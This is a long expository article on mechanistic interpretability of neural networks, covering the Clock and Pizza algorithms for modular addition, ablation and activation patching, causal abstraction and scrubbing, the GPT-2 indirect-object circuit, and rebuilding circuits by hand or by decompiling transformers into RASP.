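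The researchers also compared the two formulas with the logits of the fixed-attention network, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. A fairly good fit is not enough reason to accept an explanation, because without the Pizza formula for comparison, the Clock formula might have looked partly right when it was wrong for this network.

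These networks agree on every answer, but their logits differ, so someone who saw the logits could use the distance test without examining the networks' internals. How much someone can learn about an algorithm from a network's behaviour therefore depends on how much detail they record.

Even the logits don't show conclusively which algorithm a network uses. Zhong and colleagues prove that the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| appears, up to its sign, whenever the four sines and cosines are added in a way that treats a and b alike, so several different circuits could produce it. For this reason, they define Pizza by the pattern in the logits, which makes it a family of methods rather than a single circuit. A table like the one in Block's machine could also store all the logits without computing an angle.

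To see when networks learn each algorithm, the researchers trained many transformers with attention at different points between fixed and ordinary. As attention got closer to ordinary, the learned algorithm changed sharply from Pizza to Clock. In wider networks, this change happened closer to ordinary attention, perhaps because their layers of neurons were more powerful. Some networks seemed to use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

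That comparison left out most of the networks. Only 34 per cent of the fully accurate one-layer transformers arranged numbers in circles, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent for those with two to four layers. The others arranged them in lines or looping curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for future work. Even if the Clock and Pizza turned out to be the same algorithm, these other networks might use a different one.

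### Are the Clock and Pizza the same algorithm?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the difference between the Clock and Pizza is much smaller than it seemed. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, studied transformers with both kinds of attention, as well as networks with no attention at all. In the first layer, a typical neuron's total, before the rule that replaces negative totals with zero, was close to

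cos(wa + p) + cos(wb + q)

where p and q are fixed shifts. This is a sum of two waves, with no multiplication, even in networks that were supposed to use the Clock.

The networks' overall strategy has been compared to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 satisfies both. To add modulo 91, you can therefore add modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then find the one number from 0 to 90 that fits both results.

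This exact method is impossible modulo 59 or 113, because they are prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 has the same value for all numbers with the same remainder on division by 6, so it sorts the numbers into exact groups. Modulo 67, the groups are no longer exact, but a neuron can still respond to a set of numbers that lie close together on the wave. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers in a different way, and only the right answer fits them all well.

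They also prove that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six randomly chosen frequencies modulo 113 give at least a 90 per cent chance that the right answer outscores every other by a tenth of the maximum score. For modulus 11,300, nine frequencies are enough. This is consistent with the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found, and explains why a network can do without the other fifty or so.

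On this view, the Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one abstract algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, which explores a set of connected points by visiting all the neighbours of a point before going further. Two programmers can both write a breadth-first search even if one keeps track of the points with a queue and the other with a linked list.

The theory may fit so many networks partly because its central idea is broad. The researchers call their blurred groups "approximate cosets". Any run of neighbouring points on a circle can be one, and they acknowledge that every wave-shaped neuron satisfies their theorem about such groups. The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Replacing neurons with fitted waves left networks fully accurate across a wide range of training settings, although transformers needed more complicated waves after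 the first layer. Networks that learned to add modulo 66 also tended to use frequencies that give exact groups, as the comparison with remainders would suggest.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". They took all the first-layer neurons with the same frequency and plotted their totals for every pair of inputs. If the Clock description were right, the ordinary transformer should give a circle, because the Clock's result depends only on a + b. Pizza should give a filled disc, because midpoints can lie anywhere inside the circle. Both kinds of transformer gave a disc, including the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and published.

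A network that received the two inputs side by side, instead of combining them first, produced a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which keeps the two angles separate. Adding the matching coordinates of the two circles flattens this torus into the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore suggest that all these networks follow the same route from a torus to a circle of answers, with different shapes along the way.

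This is consistent with what Nanda and colleagues' ablations showed. They mostly studied the neurons' activations, after negative totals had been set to zero, and found cos w(a+b) there. The 2025 papers looked at the totals before that step. A network can add waves first and still end up with cos w(a+b), as the angle-doubling trick in Pizza shows. The earlier work established that the network uses this quantity, but was weaker evidence of how the network computes it.

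The 2025 results still show some difference between the two kinds of transformer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each type and found that neither of the older tests always separates ordinary attention from fixed attention. But on the gradient test, the two groups differed by 0.78 on a standard statistical measure, a difference the paper calls very strong. The paper also reports that, with ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons contain an extra wave that depends directly on a + b, so attention does a little of the multiplying that the Clock requires. The two kinds of transformer probably share most of their algorithm and differ in how much they multiply.

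*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a very different kind of network, an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures. The generator uses similar methods, representing its inputs as waves and combining them with trigonometric identities.

### What makes two algorithms the same?

The disagreement is partly about facts, such as whether attention multiplies the two waves, and partly about what counts as the same algorithm. Requiring only that two programs compute the same function would make the school method and the doubling method of multiplication the same algorithm, while requiring the programs to be identical would mean that renaming a variable creates a new one. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) proposes measuring the distance between programs instead of sorting them into "same" and "different".

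An older paper with the same main title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008), argues that no precise definition could capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". It uses the example of Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. Modern textbooks usually give a version with division. For 30 and 12, it divides 30 by 12 to get a remainder of 6, then finds that 6 divides 12 exactly, so the answer is 6. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, going from 30 and 12 to 18 and 12, then 6 and 12, then 6 and 6. Most mathematicians call both versions Euclid's algorithm, but the subtraction version takes more steps, and a child who hasn't learned division can use it.

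Blass and colleagues think that whether two programs count as the same algorithm depends on the purpose. Someone who runs a program on a small device may care about its speed and memory use, while a mathematician who wants to extend it to new cases may care only about the underlying idea. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* defines an algorithm as a class of programs that are essentially the same, but describes the choice of which programs belong together as subjective.

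Even one person with one purpose can have trouble deciding whether two programs use the same algorithm. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, picks an item from a list and divides the others into those that belong before it and those that belong after. A common variant looks at three items and picks the one with the middle value. Few people would call this a new algorithm, and using five items seems like another trivial change. But if the number keeps growing, the program eventually has to find the middle value of the whole list, which is almost as hard as sorting it. By then the program hardly looks like quicksort, although no single change made it a different algorithm.

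*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* handles the problem by comparing networks at a chosen level of detail. In one experiment, the researchers built transformers by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their methods sorted the list first, and two looked for duplicates. They made 100 variants of each method and compared the variants' internal activity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 among the different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and looking for duplicates. All the networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so their answers would have shown little of this difference. The measure also makes sameness a matter of degree, which seems right for the Clock and Pizza.

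A claim that two networks use the same algorithm is incomplete unless it specifies the level of description. The Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms if we want to predict which sums will go wrong when a network loses a circle, because only the Pizza has trouble with numbers that are nearly opposite each other on a circle. The difference hardly matters if we want to explain why five frequencies are enough.

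### Different solutions in recurrent networks

Most evidence from outside arithmetic comes from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed their activations from each step into the next. Neuroscientists use these networks as models of brain circuits and often analyse a single trained network in detail, which is risky if another network could do the same task differently.

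Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, including comparing two values separated by a delay and tracking a position from a series of movements. They trained the networks for each task to the same level of error, then measured how much the networks varied in their weights, in how their activity changed over time, and in their behaviour on sequences twice as long as those in training. They call this variation degeneracy, a term biologists use when different structures do the same job.

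Harder tasks made the networks' activity more similar, presumably because fewer solutions work, but made their weights less similar. This is a reason not to judge algorithms by comparing weights directly. Larger networks were more alike in all three respects, as were networks trained with a penalty that favours fewer or simpler connections.

Huang and Rajan also varied how strongly training changed the features a network started with. Stronger changes made the networks' activity more similar but their behaviour on long sequences less similar. So networks with similar activity on familiar inputs can behave differently on unfamiliar ones. These results do not show how many distinct algorithms the networks learned, because similarity in activity does not reveal which algorithms they use.

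*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with identical settings learned qualitatively different solutions to several tasks, and that these solutions fell into a handful of classes. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also reports several distinct internal structures among networks trained on the same task with the same loss. It cites earlier work on a memory task in which some networks stored information in the timing of their activity and others in its rate.

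When several solutions to a task work, a penalty that is not part of the task can determine which one a network uses. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) finds this in a simplified network that has to remember a stimulus. If large weights are penalised, the network holds the memory in a single pattern of activity, which is also what standard training tends to produce. If high activity is penalised, the network spreads the memory over many patterns and briefly amplifies it.

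## Does changing the inside show that an explanation is right?

A neuron can track a quantity that the network never uses, just as a speedometer tracks a car's speed without turning the wheels. Researchers therefore change activations and see what happens to the output.

Changing the inside of a network tests an explanation only if someone has first used the explanation to predict what the change will do. This is harder than predicting the network's ordinary answers, because the change can put the network in a state that no input would produce. According to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), having a particular causal structure means that certain statements about what would happen under such interventions are true of the network.

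### Removing a part

Ablation is the simplest intervention. Neuroscientists study damaged brains to learn what the damaged region did, and ablation applies the same idea to networks. A researcher replaces the activation of one part with something uninformative, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and compares the output with the original. The replacement can be zero (zero ablation), the part's average activation over many inputs (mean ablation), or its activation on another input chosen at random (resampling ablation).

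The distance network described earlier shows how much the choice matters. It adds max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x). If x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 9, all equally likely, the first neuron's average activation is 1.65.

| First neuron | Output for 7 and 4 | Output for 4 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 3 | 3 |
| Set to zero | 0 | 3 |
| Set to its average | 1.65 | 4.65 |
| Copied from a run on 9 and 2 | 7 | 10 |

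Someone who can only predict the network's ordinary answers can fill in just the first row of the table, while someone who knows how the network works can fill in every row.

For the inputs 4 and 7, the first neuron is already at zero, so setting it to zero changes nothing. Setting it to its average makes the answer wrong. The first ablation suggests that the neuron is irrelevant to this input, but the second suggests that it matters. Both results are correct, since the neuron adds nothing to the answer, but the answer is right only because the neuron stays at zero.

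Ablation also gives little information about what a part does. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, observe that ablation studies try to find out whether a network uses a concept and do not describe how. Nanda and colleagues' ablations, for instance, showed that their network needed five particular frequencies, but researchers later disagreed about how it combined them.

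### Copying a value from another run

Activation patching is more informative because it replaces one meaningful value with another. It takes two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run the network on the source and record the activation at a chosen location.
2. Run the network on the base, but overwrite the activation at that location with the recorded one.
3. Let the rest of the computation finish and read the output.

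Geiger and colleagues call this swap an "interchange intervention." To test an explanation, the researcher makes the same swap in the proposed algorithm and checks whether its output matches the network's.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network first stores a + b at some location and then adds c. Normally, the input (1, 2, 3) gives 6. If the researcher patches the stored value from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3), the network should add 4 + 5 to 3 and output 12.

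An output of 12 would count against several other hypotheses. If the network made no use of the location, the output would stay at 6, and if the location held only one of the numbers, the output would be 9. But 12 is also what we would get if the location held b + c, since 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, or a + c, since 4 + 2 + 6 = 12. Each number in the source is exactly 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so replacing any two of them has the same effect. A different source separates the hypotheses:

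| What the location holds | Output, source (4, 5, 6) | Output, source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 11 |
| c | 9 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |

For this reason, Geiger and colleagues require the network and the algorithm to agree for every combination of base and source. With numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs, so there are a million patches.

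Patching differs from probing, in which researchers train a small model to read some quantity off a network's activations. A probe might find c at the location even if the network never used it there. Patching from (1, 2, 9) into (1, 2, 3) would test whether the network uses it. If the output stays at 6, whatever the location records about c has no effect on this answer.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction turns this test into a definition. Let L be the network, H the proposed algorithm, and i an intervention on the network. Let τ be a translation from the network's activations to the values of the algorithm's variables, and ω a translation from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. In the 2023 paper, Geiger and colleagues require that

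τ(Solve(L[i])) = Solve(H[ω(i)])

for every intervention that ω covers. Solve(L[i]) means all the values in the network after it has run with the intervention in place. The equation requires two routes to lead to the same result. One intervenes on the network and translates what comes out, and the other translates the intervention and carries it out on the algorithm.

Interpretability researchers mostly use a version called constructive abstraction, in which the translation has to work piece by piece. The researcher sorts the network's parts into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable in the algorithm and one for parts to ignore. Each variable's value then depends only on its own group.

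An algorithm can match a network on every input and still fail this test. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers with three neurons:

½ × (max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x) + max(0, x + y))

For 7 and 4 this is ½ × (3 + 0 + 11) = 7. They simplify the network to a two-step algorithm, which checks whether x is at least as large as y, then outputs x if so and y otherwise. The first two neurons are supposed to hold the result of the check. Suppose we take the values of both neurons from a run on 4 and 7 and patch them into a run on 7 and 4. This reverses the result of the check, so the algorithm outputs 4, but the network outputs ½ × (0 + 3 + 11) = 7.

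Geiger and colleagues present the two-step algorithm as an abstraction of the network, but it satisfies their equation only if interventions are limited to the inputs. The network adds the distance between the two numbers to their sum and halves the total, never selecting one of them.

Real networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches for which the two outputs agree:

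IIA = average over i of [1 if output of τ(L[i]) = output of H[ω(i)], otherwise 0]

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) points out that researchers know the algorithm's output ahead of time but have to run the network to learn what it does. If the base and the source are always the same input, interchange accuracy reduces to ordinary agreement on outputs. Otherwise it can be much stricter. Suppose a location in the adding network holds b + c, and someone proposes an algorithm in which it holds a + b. The algorithm predicts every ordinary answer correctly, but its interchange accuracy over all possible patches is only 6.7 per cent.

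In their 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues applied the test to two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences were deliberately awkward, such as "every baker eats no bread", which contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A network based on BERT, a language model already trained on ordinary text, scored 88 per cent on a hard test, while a recurrent network scored 46 per cent. Patching showed that the first network partly followed an algorithm that compares matching phrases and combines the results, but it found no sign of the algorithm in the second. This is good evidence about the first network. The comparison would be more striking if the second network had also been accurate, because a network that fails the task is unlikely to contain the algorithm for it.

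### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests all the parts of an explanation at once. The researchers start from the output and work backwards, replacing each activation with one from another input that the explanation treats as equivalent. If a part supposedly records only whether a number is greater than 3, its activation for 8 should work as well as its activation for 5. Parts that the explanation treats as unimportant get activations from any input. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before. The researchers prefer real activations because the usual claim is that a part carries no relevant information, and replacing its activation with zero or an average tests a different claim.

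They tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. They measured how much of the network's performance each explanation recovered, with 0 per cent set at its performance with shuffled labels and 100 per cent at the intact network's performance. Two partial explanations recovered 88 and 84 per cent. A more detailed explanation that combined them recovered 72 per cent, because it permitted more replacements and so exposed more errors. In a second network, they studied induction, which means continuing a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier, the network predicts B when A comes up again. The standard explanation of induction recovered only 35 per cent, and a more complicated one recovered 86 per cent.

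Redwood Research acknowledges that the method can miss errors. The method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and an explanation can score too well by leaving out parts of the network that hurt performance. One of the researchers later wrote that the project mainly contributed negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research a few months afterwards. The researcher thinks nobody has produced a very faithful explanation of a network that isn't a toy.

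### Reverse engineering as the ability to make repairs

The tests so far start with an intervention and determine its effect. An engineer usually has the opposite problem of finding a change that produces a desired effect. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) bases its definition on this problem, starting from the biologist Lazebnik's view that understanding a system means being able to fix it.

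Under their definition, anyone who claims to have reverse-engineered a system must produce a program no longer than M bits. The program receives a description of a desired behaviour and must return the smallest set of interventions that would produce it, or report that no set of L or fewer would work. Each intervention changes what one node computes at one moment. The program may also test up to Q sets of interventions on the system.

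The limit on length matters because an exact copy of a network could also answer any question about interventions by simulating them, and so could a long enough table of interventions and their effects. The requirement to use as few interventions as possible rules out replacing the whole system with one that already behaves as desired.

One of their examples is a square grid of N × N nodes in which a message travels along the diagonal from one corner to the other. The task is to make the message come out at some other node. For the node in column 7 and row 3, this takes four interventions, which lead the message off the diagonal. The program only has to reduce the larger coordinate until the two are equal, so its memory use grows with the logarithm of N, even though the grid has N² nodes.

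Gurushankar and Grover also prove that no general procedure can reverse-engineer every system in this sense. The proof covers systems whose nodes can hold infinitely many values, with no trial interventions allowed. This matters less in practice, because real computers store numbers with finite precision, and we may still be able to understand a particular system even if no procedure works for all of them. A larger drawback is that the definition is very demanding. The paper solves only toy examples, and few interpretability results would come close to meeting the definition.

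### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described what was then, as far as they knew, the largest attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from start to finish. They gave GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, unfinished sentences along the lines of "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed a drink to", where the next word should be the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The average gap between the two names' logits was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

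A simple algorithm is enough for the task. It finds all the names so far, removes any that occur twice and outputs the one that is left. Wang and colleagues proposed that the model does this with 26 of its 144 attention heads, the separate attention operations that make up each attention layer. There are three main groups:

- Duplicate-token heads notice at the second "John" that the name has already occurred.
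- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass this on to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John".
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the logits. They used path patching, which changes only what one head sends directly to another part of the network. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, where no name is the obvious answer. A few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to a given name. For the three name-movers, that name was among the top five candidates more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

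The simple algorithm did not explain some of the findings. Two heads copied names with the opposite sign, which made the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong. Other heads, which they called backup name-movers, did little until the researchers removed the name-movers, and then took over their function.

Wang and colleagues set three tests for the circuit. It is faithful if it can do the task as well as the whole model, complete if it includes every part that the model uses for the task, and minimal if it includes nothing irrelevant. Faithfulness alone would be too easy a test. A circuit without the backup heads could pass it, but if someone then removed the name-movers from both the circuit and the model, the circuit would fail and the model would still do the task. The 26-head circuit did much better than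 a simpler one that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest tests.

The explanation also covers only attention. When Wang and colleagues tested the circuit, they did not intervene on the layers of neurons between the attention layers. In separate experiments, they removed all of these layers except the first, and the model could no longer do the task. The removed layers therefore do something necessary that the three-step algorithm doesn't include.

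### How far the scores depend on the method

A circuit's score depends partly on how the researchers remove everything else. Wang and colleagues found that setting activations to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the average activation as a constant. They instead replaced activations with their averages over the sentences with three different names. The original sentences all repeat a name, so averages over those would still have contained the information that some name occurs twice, and the removed parts would have helped with the task. The Redwood researchers tried causal scrubbing on the same task, and one of them called the results "mediocre".

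*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies statistical tests to six published circuits to check three properties that circuits are supposed to have. The tests check whether the circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it has no unnecessary parts. Circuits that people had built into a model by hand met these criteria, while circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. This suggests that the tests work and that the discovered circuits are approximations.

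The wording of the examples matters too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports circuits that an automated method found for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, each with 5 per cent of the model's connections. One circuit came from sentences like the one above, where the names appear in the order Mary, John, John, Mary. Higher scores mean that a circuit reproduces the behaviour better, and this one scored −0.12 on such sentences and 0.20 on sentences that start with "John and Mary" instead. A circuit from passive sentences scored −0.52 on passive sentences and −0.02 on those that start with "John and Mary". Oddly, both circuits did worse on the kind of sentence they came from. These are low scores for small circuits, so they are weak evidence against the circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand, but they are a good reason to report the method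 and examples behind any faithfulness score.

### Patches that work through a dormant pathway

A patch can produce the predicted output and still be misleading. Networks spread information over many neurons, so researchers often patch a direction, which is a particular combination of many neurons' activations. In *Position*, Lin and Liu describe how Makelov and colleagues (2024) patched what seemed to be the right direction for a known feature and got the expected change in behaviour. They then got the same change by patching a direction at right angles to the first. The effect therefore could not show that the network used the first direction.

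Three neurons are enough to show how this can happen. For an input x, let the first neuron hold x, the second always hold 0, and the third hold x. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it always equals x. The first neuron equals the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so only the third carries information about the input to the output.

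Now take 2 as the base and 6 as the source, and suppose a researcher believes that the network stores x in the average of the first two neurons. This average is 1 for the base and 3 for the source. To patch it, the researcher raises both neurons by 2:

| | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Source, x = 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
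| Base with patched average | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The patched network outputs 6, as the researcher predicted, and would do so for any other source in the same way. But the patch worked by activating the second neuron, which is always 0 in ordinary use.

The mistake is easy to find here because patching each neuron separately changes the output only for the third, and the patched state contains a value that no input produces. The same checks can help in larger networks. Wang and colleagues patched the activations of whole heads, which makes this illusion less likely than patching directions found by a search. But the backup heads they found pose a related problem, since removing one part of the model activated another that had been idle.

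### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even if every patch works through the normal pathway, more than one explanation may pass the tests. Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that many circuits and many algorithms could pass the same tests on a single tiny network.

Redundancy can give a network several circuits for the same behavior. Suppose two neurons detect the same word and the network answers "yes" if either is active. Either neuron is enough to produce all the right answers, so each forms a faithful circuit with nothing superfluous. Only the circuit with both neurons is complete, but it would fail a simple test of minimality, because removing either neuron leaves the answers unchanged.

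Several algorithms can also fit one circuit. Suppose the adding network holds a, b and c in three separate neurons, and its output neuron adds all three in a single step. Someone who thinks the network adds a and b first can group the first two neurons and patch them together. Patching them from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as predicted, and all million patches succeed. Someone who thinks the network adds b and c first, or a and c first, can group those two neurons instead and also get a perfect score, even though the network computes none of these intermediate sums.

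For many purposes, the differences between the three algorithms don't matter, because the order of addition doesn't change the result. This agrees with the view that whether algorithms count as the same depends on the level of description. But a researcher who reported that the network "stores a + b" would be wrong, because the sum appears only in the translation τ, which maps the activations 4 and 5 to 9.

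### When the translation does the work

A translation that can add can also do other operations, such as subtraction. Suppose somebody claims that the same three-neuron network computes the difference d = a − b and then outputs d + 2b + c. This equals a + b + c, so the outputs are right. To patch d from a run on (9, 2, 0) into a run on (1, 2, 3), the researcher translates the first two activations, 1 and 2, into d = −1 and b = 2. The researcher then replaces −1 with the new difference, 7, and translates back, which gives activations of 9 and 2. The network outputs 9 + 2 + 3 = 14, and the claimed algorithm also gives 7 + 4 + 3 = 14, so the explanation passes even though the network never subtracts.

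Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that if researchers put no restriction on the translation, any algorithm can fit any network that keeps its inputs distinct and can produce each answer. When a layer has a different activation for every input, a powerful enough translation can recover the input from the activation. It can then run the proposed algorithm itself, make the requested change, and pick an activation that leads the network to the required output.

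Researchers generally respond to this objection by restricting the translation. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses distributed alignment search, a method for finding an algorithm's variables by learning a rotation of the network's activations. A rotation can pick out a variable spread over many neurons, but it cannot store a table of answers. Even the translation into d and b above isn't a rotation, because it changes the distances between points.

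If the translation is restricted to rotations, a correct explanation may get a low score because the network stores a variable in a more complicated way that a rotation misses. Researchers who use rotations therefore assume that the network stores its variables simply enough for a rotation to find them, and interchange accuracy alone does not show whether they are right. They can check how much the translation contributes to the score by fitting one of the same kind to an untrained network. If the score is just as high there, the trained network's score is little evidence of what it has learned.

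### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu think researchers should state assumptions like these openly, as economists do when they claim that one thing causes another. They write that "Validation is not identification". A high score shows that an explanation is consistent with the experiments, but identifying the mechanism also requires reasons to think no other mechanism would have produced the same results. The three assumptions they list for activation patching are that the chosen parts include every causal pathway, that patching does not activate a circuit that is normally inactive, and that the measured quantity captures the behaviour being studied.

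*Position* proposes that papers state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim. Under this proposal, they would also name the strategy that supports the claim, list its assumptions, test at least one assumption or explain what would count against it, and discuss what follows if the assumptions fail. Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Six partly discussed them, and five of the ten treated a score as causal support without separating the two.

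Lin and Liu chose those ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but its coders worked from titles, abstracts and similar details, where such a section wouldn't appear. Lin and Liu don't claim to have measured how common the problem is. They write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways, which is somewhat unfair, because the 2022 paper reported the backup heads and its completeness test was meant to catch such parts.

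The proposal doesn't depend on the audits. Lin and Liu expect some people to object that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need causal claims. They reply that such papers can avoid the requirement by dropping the causal vocabulary. They answer the objection that formal rules are premature by saying that they are only asking papers to state assumptions their experiments already rely on. They accept that the new sections could turn into boilerplate, and want reviewers to watch for it. That danger seems real, but a false assumption is easier to find once somebody has written it down.

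For the adding network, if all million patches succeeded, this would establish that the location supplies a + b to the final answer and that nothing it records about c affects that answer. This would rule out every explanation that predicts a different result for even one patch, including many that predict all the ordinary outputs correctly. It would not settle whether the network adds a and b at that location or keeps them separate until the last step. To find out, a researcher could compare the activations there for (4, 5, 6) and (3, 6, 6). If the location stores only the sum, they will be the same.

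## Can the algorithm be rebuilt without copying the network?

An explanation can do well on intervention tests and still be vague. In Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2, for example, some attention heads steer later ones away from "John". A reader can accept this without knowing how strongly the heads steer, or what they do with a sentence that contains four names. Anyone building a system that works the same way would have to specify these details, and would soon find out if they got them wrong.

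*My definition of understanding*, a short essay on neuroscience, counts this ability among the requirements for understanding. The builder must be able to make a working system from scratch and understand the new system as well as the original. The essay also concedes that the test gets easier as the ready-made parts get bigger. Designing a face detector from pixels is hard, but anyone can put a finished one into a larger system. Likewise, most programming languages have a function for absolute values, so one short line could reproduce the answers of the distance network described earlier while leaving out everything the two neurons do.

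### Writing, decompiling and copying

There are three ways to get a second version of a network, and they demand very different amounts of understanding:

- Writing weights by hand starts from an idea, such as "one neuron for when x is larger and one for when y is larger". The builder chooses weights that carry it out, without looking at the trained values.
- Decompilation starts from the trained weights and translates them into a readable program, such as "if x is larger, return x − y, and otherwise return y − x".
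- Training a copy means collecting the network's answers and training a second network to reproduce them. Nobody has to know the algorithm, and the resulting surrogate rebuilds the behaviour only.

Like Olah's surrogate, the copy may work differently from the original. If someone trained a copy of the distance network on positive numbers alone, it might end up with three neurons:

2 max(0, x − y) − max(0, x) + max(0, y)

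For 7 and 4 this is 6 − 7 + 4 = 3, and for 4 and 7 it is 0 − 4 + 7 = 3. The copy gives the correct answer for every pair of positive numbers but gives wrong answers below zero.

| Inputs | Original network | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 7 | 3 | 3 |
| −7 and −4 | 3 | 0 |
| −4 and −7 | 3 | 6 |

### Curve detectors written by hand

The best-known early attempt to rebuild part of a trained network used InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from Google. It has a family of ten neurons that respond to curves, each at a different orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network builds these neurons, then used the main ideas to write their own version from scratch.

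The earliest neurons respond to small edges and stripes at particular angles. Later layers combine these into short lines, then into longer lines and rough curves, and finally into the curves themselves. At every stage, a neuron gives positive weight to smaller shapes that lie along the outline of the shape it detects. A neuron for an arch adds up evidence for a level line at the top and slanting lines at the sides. The other curve neurons use rotated versions of the same pattern, so one short description covers most of a circuit with about 50,000 parameters.

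One of the researchers turned this description into a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, without consulting the trained values. The team then showed both networks computer-drawn curves of many sizes and orientations. The artificial neurons' activations came close to those of the natural ones, although they handled colours and textures less well. The comparison covered only the curve neurons' own activity, so it did not measure how much of InceptionV1's accuracy on photographs would return if somebody removed its curve neurons and put the artificial ones in their place.

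*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a philosophical paper on explaining AI systems, takes the resemblance as a sign that the researchers had divided the circuit into the right parts. The resemblance alone doesn't show this, because different early layers could produce the same response to a drawn curve. The conclusion is still reasonable, since Cammarata and colleagues had found the intermediate lines and rough curves in InceptionV1 before anyone rebuilt them.

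### Decompiling transformers into RASP

RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing, is a programming language whose operations mirror what a transformer can do. A "select" operation specifies which positions in a text each position draws on, such as those that hold the same token. An "aggregate" operation then averages the values at the selected positions, and the two operations together describe attention. Element-wise operations describe the layers of neurons, which change the value at each position without using values from any other.

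Since 2023 a tool called Tracr has been able to compile RASP programs into the weights of a transformer. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, go in the opposite direction, and they start from transformers that ordinary training produced. Their method has three stages:

1. They translate the whole network into a program with a separate variable for each route that information can take through the layers. The program gives exactly the network's outputs, provided that linear operations can stand in for the network's rescaling steps, known as layer normalisation.
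2. They delete every operation that makes almost no difference to the output, which is a form of ablation.
3. They replace tables of learned numbers with named operations, such as "select matching tokens", wherever the program still behaves like the network. Where no named operation fits, they inspect which inputs lead to which outputs.

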